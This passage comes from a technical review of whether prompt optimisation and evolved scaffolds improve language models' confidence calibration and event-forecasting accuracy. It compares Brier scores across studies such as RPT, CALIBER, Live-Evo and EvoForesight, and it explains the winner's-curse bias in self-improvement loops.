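| Formula, GPT-5 | 72.3 → 84.0 | 0.272 → 0.129 | 0.026 | 73.5 → 75.5 | 0.262 → 0.246 | −0.004 |
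| Formula, GPT-5-mini | 72.3 → 74.0 | 0.272 → 0.256 | −0.001 | 73.5 → 72.5 | 0.262 → 0.260 | 0.012 |
| Formula, Gemini Pro | 72.3 → 74.0 | 0.272 → 0.239 | 0.016 | 73.5 → 74.5 | 0.262 → 0.255 | −0.003 |
| Formula, Flash-Lite | 72.3 → 73.5 | 0.272 → 0.262 | −0.002 | 73.5 → 74.5 | 0.262 → 0.255 | −0.003 |

On HotpotQA with GPT-5, RPT's Brier score fell by 0.197, and the rise in accuracy accounts for about 0.129 of that. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the rise in accuracy accounts for 0.091 of the 0.092 fall, and the model's confidence seems to have hardly changed. Accuracy leaves more than 0.02 of the fall in Brier score unexplained in four of the twelve cases for RPT, three of them with GPT-5, and in two for GEPA, both on HotpotQA. With GPT-5-mini as its optimiser, GEPA gained nothing on LiveBench-Math and lost a point on Formula.

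The check is rough. If a model states 95% confidence on every answer instead of 100%, each extra percentage point of accuracy lowers its Brier score by 0.009 instead of 0.01, so the check slightly overstates the effect of accuracy. The LiveBench-Math score is also an average over four kinds of problem, so it may not equal the share of correct answers.

### What is left for calibration proper

The remaining 0.068 on HotpotQA is a real improvement in how well confidence matches accuracy, but it may come only from lower confidence on every answer. The highest level in the optimised prompt's confidence table is 0.85. At 68.4% accuracy, a model that stated 0.85 for every answer would have a Brier score of 0.244, close to the measured 0.241. Other patterns of confidence could give the same score, and the published figures do not show which one occurred.

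Recalibration is a stricter comparison. Its simplest form replaces every stated confidence with the model's overall accuracy *a*, which gives a Brier score of *a*(1 − *a*). On HotpotQA, this would give 0.216 with the optimised prompt, better than the measured 0.241. With the starting prompt it would give 0.247, almost as low as the 0.241 reached by the search, but without improving the answers. Estimating *a* from RPT's 300 development questions would typically add less than 0.001 to the score.

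This constant gives a better Brier score than the one measured for RPT in ten of the twelve cases. The exceptions are LiveBench-Math and Formula with GPT-5, where RPT scored 0.174 and 0.129, compared with 0.208 and 0.134 for the constant. The LiveBench-Math result is the best sign that an optimised prompt made the model's confidence informative, but it comes from one run on 122 problems.

The appendix does not settle the matter. It reports neither ECE nor AUROC, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues did not run RPT with the calibration signal switched off. RPT's task scores in the accuracy and calibration comparisons agree in 11 of 12 cases, so these are probably the same runs. Without that control, the results cannot show whether the feedback about confidence produced the remaining gain or whether a search for accuracy alone would have found it too. Edits about confidence tended to precede a lower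 Brier score on the optimisation set, but so did edits that told the model to verify its answer or match the level of detail the question required. The researchers treat these links as associations.

### Other ways of optimising prompts for confidence

Kriz, Janes and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt4Trust*, lowered stated confidence by a much larger margin than RPT. They trained a small language model to write an extra prompt for each question, while the weights of the task model, which answers multiple-choice questions about medical images, stayed fixed. If the task model states confidence *p*, the prompt writer receives a reward of

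$$r = \begin{cases}\ln p & \text{if the answer is right}\\ \ln(1-p) - 1 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

The extra penalty of 1 is meant to discourage confident errors, but because it doesn't depend on *p*, it doesn't change which stated confidence scores best. It only makes right answers worth more.

With the trained prompt writer, ECE on 2,000 test questions fell from 0.517 to 0.163 and the Brier score fell from 0.523 to 0.264. Adding the same fixed prompt to every question lowered ECE only to 0.493. Accuracy rose from 40.4% to 46.0%, partly because more replies had a valid format. Among valid replies, the only ones that count towards the Brier score, accuracy rose from about 44.8% to 46.6%, so nearly all of the Brier gain came from changed confidence. Stating 46.6% confidence on every question would have scored 0.249, slightly better than the trained prompt writer.

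In *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the task model plays a betting game before it starts work. It answers 50 TruthfulQA questions, stating its confidence each time, and gains or loses points under a scoring rule. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. The record of the game, with a running verdict such as "overconfident", then goes before every new question, followed by an instruction to think step by step. The method does not search for or select prompts, but the prompt contains scored feedback on the model's confidence.

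Fang and colleagues tested four models on three other sets of questions and varied the two factors separately, so theirs is the clearest experiment of the group.

| Added to the prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.641 |
| Record of the game | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.288 | 0.658 |
| "Think step by step" | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.176 | 0.692 |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.166 | 0.677 |

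Most of the improvement came from step-by-step reasoning, which raised accuracy by 14 points. Adding the record of the game then lowered the Brier score by 0.010 but made the model slightly worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

The choice of scoring rule seems to matter little. Fang and colleagues also tried a rule that, at a given confidence, adds as many points for a right answer as it subtracts for a wrong one. This rule isn't proper, though they call it that, because the highest permitted confidence earns the highest expected score whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong. Even so, ECE was only 0.011 worse on average. The models may have responded mainly to being told they were overconfident.

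A third method optimises the solved examples in a prompt. Chen, Ju and Qi (2026), in *How Confident Is the First Token?*, worked on classification, where the first token of the reply largely determines the label. They measure how undecided the model is at that point by the entropy *H* of its 50 likeliest first tokens, and adjust this for how common the predicted label is:

$$U = \log_{10}\!\big(H\,(1-P_{\text{label}})^2 + 10^{-8}\big)$$

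The prompt includes the examples that the model labels correctly with the lowest *U*. When a new question has a high *U*, the program looks up similar labelled cases and queries the model again.

With Qwen2.5 7B, average accuracy on six datasets rose from 72.1% to 78.1%. The choice of examples contributed only 1.75 points of this, and the rest came with the lookups. Calibration was measured only in a test of the adjustment for common labels, which lowered average ECE from 0.194 to 0.180 and the Brier score from 0.206 to 0.192. Almost all of that improvement came from one dataset, CB, where the adjustment also raised accuracy from 60.7% to 82.1%. On the other five, average ECE changed by less than 0.002. Chen and colleagues took confidence from token probabilities, so the result does not apply to the confidence a model states in writing.

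Hand-written prompts also have a mixed record. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found no prompting strategy that consistently improved calibration on questions about medical images. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) compared six ways of asking for confidence. Some produced a wider spread of stated confidence, but the models remained highly confident in wrong answers.

Presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence value looks more promising. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that this change to the surrounding program improved calibration by up to 26%. Models had given up to 26% higher confidence to an answer of their own than to the same answer from a user. RPT could not have found this change, because its prompts request the answer and the confidence in a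 single reply.

### Compared with retraining and recalibration

Training can change how well a model judges its own answers. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) had models state their confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. They trained the first number to match the share of several attempts at the problem that succeeded, and the second to match whether the particular answer was right. A separate reward for correct answers protected accuracy.

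After 500 training steps, the 7-billion-parameter model's ECE on mathematics problems fell from 0.208 to 0.028, and its AUROC rose from 0.644 to 0.806. Finlay and colleagues used the same problems to choose which saved version to report, so these figures may slightly overstate the improvement.

The table compares the changes. The last column shows the Brier score for a constant confidence equal to the final accuracy. For REHEARSE, it shows the average score using a separate constant confidence for each combination of model and test.

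| Method and task | What changes | Accuracy or task score | Brier | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPT with GPT-5, HotpotQA | Prompt | 55.5 → 68.4 | 0.438 → 0.241 | 0.216 |
| RPT with GPT-5, LiveBench-Math | Prompt | 58.1 → 70.5 | 0.347 → 0.174 | 0.208 |
| RPT with GPT-5, Formula | Prompt | 72.3 → 84.0 | 0.272 → 0.129 | 0.134 |
| Prompt4Trust, medical images | Extra prompt per question | 44.8 → 46.6 | 0.523 → 0.264 | 0.249 |
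| REHEARSE, three tasks | Game record and reasoning | 63.5 → 77.4 | 0.318 → 0.166 | 0.153 |
| CALIBER 7B, mathematics | Weights | 76.1 → 78.0 | 0.208 → 0.130 | 0.172 |
| CALIBER 30B, mathematics | Weights | 75.1 → 81.7 | 0.144 → 0.115 | 0.150 |

The models and tasks differ, so the falls are not comparable and the last two columns are more useful. CALIBER beats the constant by about a quarter at both sizes, which is possible only if its confidence differs between easier and harder problems. Among the prompt methods, only RPT with GPT-5 beats the constant, by 16% on LiveBench-Math and 4% on Formula.

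Finlay and colleagues also trained the smaller model for correct answers alone, a control that is missing for RPT. Its accuracy rose to 78.9%, but its Brier score stayed at about 0.21 and its AUROC dropped to 0.502, no better than chance. If a prompt search for accuracy has a similar effect, RPT's calibration signal may contribute more than the accuracy check suggests.

Recalibration after the fact is still the least resource-intensive way to reduce overconfidence. Shen's Platt curves needed 200 labelled questions each, while CALIBER's training set had 30,000 problems. But CALIBER's training raised AUROC, which the curves left unchanged. To be worth using for calibration, a prompt optimiser also has to make confidence more informative, and only RPT's two results with GPT-5 suggest that one can.

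Models do seem to contain the information that a better prompt would need to draw out. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models encode well-calibrated estimates of their own accuracy, but the direction in their internal activity that encodes these estimates is almost unrelated to the one that governs stated confidence. Adjusting the internal activity so that stated confidence matched the internal estimates gave much lower calibration error than SteerConf, which combines answers to cautiously and confidently worded prompts.

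### Whether the gain survives a change of task, wording or model

The best evidence for transfer between tasks comes from REHEARSE. Although the game used only TruthfulQA questions, its record lowered ECE on the other tasks by 0.010 to 0.060 for all four models without step-by-step reasoning. Overconfidence is evidently partly a general tendency that a model can correct when given information about it. Lengthening the game did not reliably help. Doubling it to 100 questions raised the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions, from 0.329 to 0.382.

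Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tested each RPT prompt only on the task they had optimised it for. The confidence table for HotpotQA refers to supporting passages and alternative names, so it would need rewriting for mathematics.

Training for calibration transfers better, but unevenly. Without further training, the ECE of CALIBER's smaller model fell from 0.276 to 0.082 on the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA and from 0.419 to 0.093 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Its AUROC on GPQA did not improve, so the model stated lower confidence overall, but its confidence was no better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. On SimpleQA, where it answered only 5% of the questions correctly, ECE was still 0.296.

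None of these studies reworded an optimised prompt to see whether the calibration gain persisted. Xia and colleagues found that stated confidence hardly changed under small paraphrases of an instruction, but they held the answer constant, and a paraphrase can change the answer too. Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, found that models extracting facts from medical records could look well calibrated and still give different answers when the prompt was paraphrased. Adding stability under paraphrase to the optimiser's objective reduced the number of changed answers, but sometimes reduced accuracy modestly. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) uses sensitivity to wording to improve calibration, by sampling answers to several wordings of the same question.

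Only Kriz and colleagues report a benefit that carried over to different models, finding that their prompt writer also helped two larger task models it had never trained with. RPT's experiments all used GPT-4.1 as the task model. The confidence levels in its HotpotQA prompt correct for a model that starts out almost certain of everything, so they could make a more cautious or more accurate model underconfident.

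## Whether optimisation improves forecasts of real events

The calibration tests so far used questions whose answers somebody already knew, whereas forecasting questions have no answer yet when they are asked. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) includes a question, dated 1 July, about whether British economic growth in the second quarter would exceed the first quarter's 0.6%. The statistics office published its estimate on 13 August, so on 1 July no model could have memorised the figure or found it on a website. The model has to give a probability, so its Brier score depends on both the information it has and how well the probability reflects the limits of that information.

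### What forecasting costs an optimiser

An optimiser needs a score after every round, but forecasts of real events can't be scored until the questions resolve. If each question takes a month to resolve, a search of 20 rounds takes 20 months. Each round also uses different questions, so a higher score may only mean that the questions were easier.

The quick alternative is a backtest, in which a model answers questions about past events that occurred after its training data end. The danger is leakage, since a search tool may return a page written after the event or an old page whose sidebar now shows newer headlines. Wang and colleagues used a language model to screen web pages for later information, and it withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) found faulty date filters in external search services and gave their agents a stored news archive instead.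 Optimisation increases the danger because selecting prompts for higher scores favours any that happen to retrieve more leaked pages.

Outcomes are also noisy. Suppose every event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first forecaster's expected Brier score is better by 0.010. Over 100 independent questions, the standard error of that difference is 0.009, so the worse forecaster scores better about one time in seven. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes models that trained only on the outcomes of past questions and learned to answer 50% to every question, probably because the outcomes were too noisy to learn from.

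### Thirty-eight hand-written prompts

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a control that only asked for a probability. Several prompts came from co-authors Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers' research on unusually accurate human forecasters. The four task models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. Each answered 100 yes-or-no questions about events in December 2024, after its training data ended.

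The table shows a selection. Negative changes are improvements, and each estimate has a standard error of about 0.005.

| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Average distance of forecasts from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 13.4 points |
| Ask in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 | 15.2 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | −0.011 | 15.9 |
| Think step by step | −0.011 | 17.2 |
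| Warn against overconfidence | 0.000 | 13.7 |
| Offer a tip | +0.006 | 16.0 |
| Reason in Bayesian terms | +0.030 | 19.9 |
| Propose, evaluate and select | +0.033 | 17.5 |

The best result was statistically significant on its own, but not after correcting for 37 comparisons. Only the two harmful prompts clearly differed from the control. A simpler analysis, also planned in advance, found significant gains of 0.015 to 0.019 for three prompts. However, it treated the four models' forecasts of the same event as independent evidence, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

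The Bayesian prompt made the models more confident without giving them any new evidence. Greater confidence can't fully explain the harm from this prompt, though, because step-by-step reasoning also moved forecasts away from 50% and did no harm. The warning against overconfidence changed neither the forecasts' accuracy nor their average distance from 50%.

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini and tried 18 longer prompts on the same questions. The largest gain was 0.009, from a prompt that combined all the successful ideas from research on people. Starting from historical frequencies and thinking step by step had each gained 0.011 in the first study, but combining them gained nothing. Prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic generators gained 0.003 and 0.004, while Anthropic's tool for improving an existing prompt made forecasts worse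 by 0.006. These tools don't score prompts on forecasts and select the best, as an optimiser would. The only statistically clear effect was again harmful, a loss of 0.023 from a five-step prompt written by superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records.

The models had only the text of each question to work from. Their average Brier scores in the first study ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, not far below the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Rewording a prompt cannot give a model news it lacks, but prompts might matter more when the model has evidence to weigh.

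### A prompt search scored against the crowd

Benjamin Wilson, an engineer at the forecasting platform Metaculus, tested whether automatic prompt optimisation improves forecasts in 2025, giving the task model recent news with every question. The optimiser model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote 25 prompts. It then read the task model's reasoning on the questions it had forecast worst, and produced further batches by combining and mutating the five best prompts. The search stopped after 100 prompts, each scored on 112 questions, and the leading prompts were then scored on 230 test questions. The control prompt was strong, since a bot using it with o1 had won a Metaculus tournament for bots.

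All the questions were still open. This rules out leaked outcomes, but it also means that there was nothing to score the forecasts against. Wilson therefore treated the Metaculus community's forecast as the true probability. If the crowd says *c* and the bot says *p*, the bot scores

$$S(p,c) = 100\,\big[\,c\,(\log_2 p + 1) + (1-c)\,(\log_2 (1-p) + 1)\,\big]$$

This is a rescaled log score, averaged over the two outcomes with the crowd's probabilities as weights. A forecast of 50% always scores 0, and the score is highest when *p* = *c*. On the test questions, copying the crowd would have scored 38.8. The method gives results immediately and removes the randomness of individual outcomes.

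Its flaw, which Wilson acknowledges, is that it penalises a bot for beating the crowd. If the crowd forecasts 60% and a better-informed bot forecasts 90%, the bot scores −42, while a bot that copies the crowd scores 3. If 90% is the true probability, scoring against real outcomes would give the better-informed bot an average of 53 and the copying bot 20. Moving towards the crowd probably improves a weak model's forecasts, but once a model is as good as the crowd, the score can't be used to tell better forecasts from worse ones.

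The table shows the test scores of the two best prompts from each search, with 90% margins of error.

| Task model | Control | First optimised prompt | Second optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 ± 8.0 | 0.4 ± 7.1 | 11.7 ± 4.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 ± 6.3 | 21.5 ± 4.0 | 19.7 ± 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 ± 3.9 | 16.3 ± 6.6 | 18.1 ± 3.5 |

GPT-4.1-nano's gain of 18 points is too large to be chance. However, the model could have gained 6 of those points by answering 50% every time, and the other optimised prompt did much less well. GPT-4.1's gain of 6.5 points closes about a quarter of the gap to the crowd. If the two scores were independent, the margin of error on that gain would be about 7.5 points. Both prompts were tested on the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison would be more precise, but Wilson had not yet made one. DeepSeek-R1's score did not improve.

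GPT-4.1's optimised prompts, which have the model argue as opposing teams, also beat the control on GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, which are also OpenAI models, but did worse than the control on Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. The search seems to have corrected tendencies that OpenAI's models share more than it produced advice that improves forecasting in general.

Harmful prompts were easy to find, and they also scored badly on the test questions. Wilson also noticed that prompts with "Bayesian" in their names tended to do badly, as in the 38-prompt study. An appendix to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* describes another prompt search, which barely affected performance.

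### Live-Evo and its memory of past mistakes

Besides rewording instructions, a scaffold can keep a record of what went wrong. *Live-Evo* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecasting agent whose memory grows as questions resolve. For each new question, the agent looks up lessons from similar cases, and a language model condenses them into three to five pieces of advice. The agent then forecasts once with the advice and once without it. After the question resolves, a program adds the difference between the two Brier scores to the weight of every lesson used, so that the agent retrieves helpful lessons more often. New lessons come from the worst 30% of forecasts, and the program keeps one only if it improves the forecast when the agent retries the same question.

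Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 500 questions over ten weeks from Prophet Arena, a benchmark based on prediction markets, and on a second benchmark, FutureX.

| Benchmark | Task model | Brier without memory | Brier with memory | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet Arena | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.19 | 0.14 | 20.8% |
| Prophet Arena | GPT-4.1 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 3.0% |
| Prophet Arena | GPT-5-mini | 0.16 | 0.15 | 4.5% |
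| Prophet Arena | Qwen3-8B | 0.19 | 0.18 | 3.5% |
| FutureX | GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.31 | 4.4% |
| FutureX | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 | 1.1% |
| FutureX | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.26 | 0.26 | −1.3% |
| FutureX | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.19 | 0.19 | 3.3% |

The first row is the published headline result. Its ten weekly scores average 0.189 without memory and 0.148 with it. The difference of 0.041 has a standard error of about 0.011 across weeks, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The other three models on Prophet Arena gain only 0.005 to 0.007. If their results vary as much from week to week, these gains could easily be noise. On FutureX, GPT-4.1-mini did slightly worse with memory.

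Zhang and colleagues suggest that weaker models have more room to improve and make more mistakes to learn from. That doesn't explain why Qwen3-8B, which started at the same score as GPT-4.1-mini, gained so little. In the weekly comparison on FutureX, Live-Evo averaged 0.31, while DualGraph and BATS, two research scaffolds without such a memory, averaged 0.23 and 0.25. The gap narrowed in later weeks, as expected with such a memory.

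Leaked information about outcomes may account for part of the headline gain. The events were in the past, and the agent's search tool enforced the cut-off date by adding it to the query. In a worked example, the agent had to predict an American football game between Cincinnati and Pittsburgh, and its memory included advice to look for information close to the game date. Its search returned pages that "confirm the game conclusion", and its reasoning mentioned a 33–31 victory, apparently the final score. The agent gave Cincinnati, the winner, a 55% chance, compared with 35% without memory. Both versions of the agent used the same search tool, but advice to seek the latest news could lead to more leaked pages, and the weighting rule would then reinforce that advice.

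### EvoForesight: scaffold, written skills and weights

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with Open Worlds*, present their system, EvoForesight, as recursive self-improvement. They shorten the wait for feedback with a program that reads 125 news websites every day and writes questions about events due the next day. The improvement could come from three sources. The first is the scaffold, Branchus, in which one team of agents gathers evidence and another turns it into a probability. The second is a set of written skills, which another program distils from records of past forecasts and the agents look up later. The third is retraining the model that sets the probability.

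| What changed | Comparison | Brier before | Brier after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold design | A simple search-and-reason loop against Branchus, average of four models | 0.348 | 0.335 | −0.013 |
| Written skills | Branchus without skills and after three rounds | 0.135 | 0.122 | −0.013 |
| Weights | GLM-4.7-Flash before and after two rounds of retraining | 0.651 | 0.630 | −0.021 |

The rows use different models and questions, so the changes can't be added together. The score in the scaffold comparison sums squared errors over all answer options, which doubles the usual Brier score on a question with two options. On the usual scale, the scaffold's gain would be roughly half as large.

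Chen and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures. The accuracies in the scaffold comparison are all multiples of 1/256, so it probably used 256 multiple-choice questions. If two scaffolds' forecasts typically differ by ten percentage points, the standard error of the difference in this score would be about 0.011. Against the best rival scaffold for each model, Branchus led by 0.007 with Qwen3.8-Max, 0.008 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.020 with Claude Opus 4.6, and trailed by 0.001 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Only the lead with Claude is close to two standard errors. Branchus had a more convincing lead in predicting numbers with Qwen3.8-Max, where its interval forecasts were clearly better than any rival's.

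It is unclear how much of the scaffold's advantage, if any, came from self-improvement. Chen and colleagues describe these results first as the product of full self-improvement and later as the starting point for it. They had no access to the weights of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.6, so retraining cannot explain the results with those two models. People designed the two teams and wrote an initial set of skills, which include useful websites for particular kinds of question. The rival scaffolds had the same search tools but used their own standard prompts.

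The written skills are the clearest case of automatic scaffold improvement, because the weights and the design stayed fixed. The Brier score was 0.007 below its starting level after the first round, 0.012 after the second and 0.013 after the third. Chen and colleagues say that the gains compound, but the gain per round shrank from 0.007 to 0.001, which is consistent with the first lessons being the most useful. With the skills, the agent made 18 tool calls per question instead of 32 on questions built from templates. On freely written questions, it made slightly more calls than before, and its average error in predicting numbers fell from 3.40% to 2.31%.

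One published skill has the agent estimate separately whether an event will happen and whether anyone will announce it before the deadline. On a question about a drug approval, this raised the agent's probability for the correct outcome from 52% to 56%. However, the program had derived the skill from an earlier attempt at the same question, so the example illustrates the method but does not test it.

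Retraining lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's Brier score by 3%, but its initial score was very poor. Reinforcement learning raised two other models' accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. The reward depended only on whether the option a model rated most likely was right, so it did not directly encourage accurate probabilities.

With GLM-5.1 as its model, the complete system ranked first on the public FutureX leaderboard for three weeks in a row. In the first week, its average score was 53.6, compared with 51.7 for the second-place system. The reported "195% improvement in rating" compares ratings of 1.15 and 0.39 on a scale whose zero point is arbitrary, so the percentage means little.

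Chen and colleagues also published forecasts of the 2026 Nobel Prizes before the announcements, so the outcomes could not have leaked. Only their system listed the physics laureate, Francis Halzen, but it did so in one of three runs and gave him a probability of 1%. Its total Brier score was 1.130, where lower is better. A single model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 1.064, and naming nobody would have scored 1.0.

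### How much to credit to evolved prompts and scaffolds

Access to evidence and the choice of model both seem to affect forecast accuracy more than prompt optimisation has with any capable model. Wang and colleagues gave eight recent models the same 287 questions with and without search tools. The average Brier score, converted from their own index, fell from about 0.22 to 0.19 when the models could search. This gain of 0.03 is about twice that of the best prompt in the 38-prompt study, though the questions differ. With search, the scores of the best and worst models differed by 0.06.

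Hand-designed scaffolds can also make a large difference. Goel and colleagues replayed three months of news to agents that had to forecast 330 events and could revise their forecasts daily. In their usual scaffolds, the open-weight models scored below zero, the score for making no forecast. A hand-built scaffold with forecasting guidelines and a structured memory raised their scores above zero. The researchers had developed it using a different model and questions from an earlier period, so the gain doesn't come from tuning to the test. They also saw agents treat lessons from their own notes as established facts and become overconfident, which is a risk for any system that accumulates written advice.

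A reasonable estimate is that automatically evolved prompts and scaffolds improve capable models' Brier scores by about 0.01 or less, and most of the experiments can't distinguish a gain that small from zero. Written skills in EvoForesight and lessons in Live-Evo mostly produced gains of this size. The larger improvements came with GPT-4.1-nano, which did worse with its control prompt than if it had always forecast 50%, and with GPT-4.1-mini on one of Live-Evo's two benchmarks.

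Even a gain of 0.01 would be worth having, since reusing a good prompt takes little computation. Detecting a gain that small requires far more questions than these studies used. In the 38-prompt study, the difference between two prompts' scores on a single forecast had a standard deviation of about 0.11, so an experiment needs roughly 1,000 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.01.

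## Why the winning score overstates the improvement

Most prompt searches compare candidates on far fewer than the thousand or so questions needed to detect a small gain in Brier score. Suppose the help desk tries four new instructions on 16 tickets. Each would sort 75% of all future tickets correctly, but on these 16 they happen to get 10, 12, 12 and 14 right. The search keeps the instruction with 14 and records an accuracy of 87.5%. On next month's tickets, its accuracy is about 75%. The scoring was correct, but choosing the highest score favours instructions that were lucky with the particular tickets. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize the most.

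### How much of a win is luck

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) derive the expected size of the effect for one round of a search. The optimiser model writes *K* candidates, a program scores them on *n* items, and the search picks the candidate with the largest measured gain over the current prompt. If Δ̂ is the winner's measured gain and Δ its true gain, then

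$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\Delta - \Delta] = (1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K + \mathbb{E}[c], \qquad \sigma^2 = s^2 + \frac{v}{n}, \qquad h^2 = \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}$$

- *s* is the standard deviation of the candidates' true gains, so it is zero if they are all equally good.
- *v* is the idiosyncratic variance per item, meaning the noise that affects one candidate's score but not the others'. Dividing it by *n* gives the noise in an average over *n* items.
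- *σ* is the resulting spread of the measured gains, and *h*² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences.
- *κ* with subscript *K* is the average value of the largest of *K* random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen.
- *c* is an error that all candidates share. If the current prompt happens to do badly on these items, every candidate looks better than it is. On fresh items, this error averages zero.

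Suppose four candidates are equally good and the idiosyncratic variance is 0.05 per item, which is the variance when any two of them differ in correctness on one item in ten. Since *s* and *h*² are zero, the winner's lead is entirely luck. On 16 fresh items, the noise in each score is √(0.05/16), or 5.6 percentage points, and multiplying by 1.03 gives an apparent lead of 5.8 points over the average candidate. On 256 items, the lead is 1.4 points, so using sixteen times as many items only reduces it to a quarter. With 16 candidates instead of four, the lead on 16 items grows to 9.9 points, so a longer search makes the winning score less trustworthy.

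A larger selection set also helps find the better candidate if there is one. If the true gains have a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner on 16 items appears 7.7 points better than average but is really 3.4 points better. With 256 items, it appears 5.3 points better and is really 5.0 points better.

Accepting a rewrite only if its measured gain is positive does not remove the bias, and can create one even with a single candidate. If a rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points and the measurement has a standard error of 5 points, it will look like an improvement about one time in six. In those cases, its measured gain averages 2.6 points.

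### The pre-registered test

Hu and Tang tested these ideas on small Qwen2.5 models that rewrote their own instructions for 20 rounds. In each round, the model saw four of its errors and wrote four new instructions. The best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a selection set, which stayed the same throughout the run. The tasks were sorting questions by the type of answer they seek (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers (Banking77) and school arithmetic (GSM8K). Hu and Tang measured real accuracy on 600 held-out items. They wrote down five hypotheses before the first run and ran each of four combinations of model and task with eight random seeds.

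The table shows the results when the loop kept any instruction with a higher score. The gap is the final selection-set score minus held-out accuracy. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model and task | Gap, 16 items | Gap, 64 | Gap, 256 | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 64 | Held-out gain, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
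| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

Final selection-set scores exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 items and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. The reduction in this gap was statistically significant in three of the four settings and just missed significance on Banking77, where the selection-set score rose by 12.5 points with 16 items although the instruction got no better. The log of a loop that accepts only higher scores on a reused set can never show a decline, so a steadily rising curve is weak evidence of progress.

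The results gave less support to the other hypotheses. A larger selection set produced larger held-out gains on TREC, as predicted, but not on GSM8K, where no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points and there was probably little improvement to find. An earlier exploratory run had suggested that loops with 16 items make the Banking77 instruction worse, but this did not replicate. Two stricter acceptance rules were expected to beat simply keeping the higher-scoring instruction, but both did worse on average. One shrank each measured gain according to the effects seen in a pilot study, and it ended 2.1 points behind. The other picked a winner on half of the items and required it to win on the other half as well, and it ended 1.6 points behind. Neither average difference was statistically significant, but nothing suggested that either rule helped.

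An ordinary significance test did much worse on TREC with 16 items, losing 7.4 points of gain with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one. The test counts only items that one instruction gets right and the other gets wrong. To pass at the 5% level, a candidate needs at least five wins and no losses, which is a measured gain of 31 points on 16 items. Only one rewrite passed in eight runs with the 7B model.

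### Most later rewrites made the prompt worse

In a separate set of runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate, including the rejected ones, on the held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often improved it. On TREC, 75% to 100% of first-round candidates beat the original. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites beat the instruction they were meant to replace, depending on the model and task, and on average rewrites lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a stronger model to write the candidates made little difference.

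With the newer Qwen3.5-4B, the first round produced 90% to 112% of the final gain, so the 19 further rounds added nothing on average. The older models kept improving on TREC, where later rounds roughly doubled the gain from the first. In both cases, real improvements become rarer as the prompt gets better, but the noise in the scores stays about the same, so a growing share of apparent improvements is false. On GSM8K, the loops with 64 items accepted 27 rewrites, 15 of which lowered held-out accuracy.

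When optimisation starts from a competent instruction, there may be little left to gain. Over eight seeds, with a selection set of 16 items, Qwen3.5-4B's selection-set scores rose by 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, the scores rose by 6.0 and 3.6 points and held-out accuracy by 4.6 and 2.0. Adding up the gains measured on a small selection set over successive rounds could easily suggest steady improvement when there has been none.

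### The same bias in GEPA and MIPROv2

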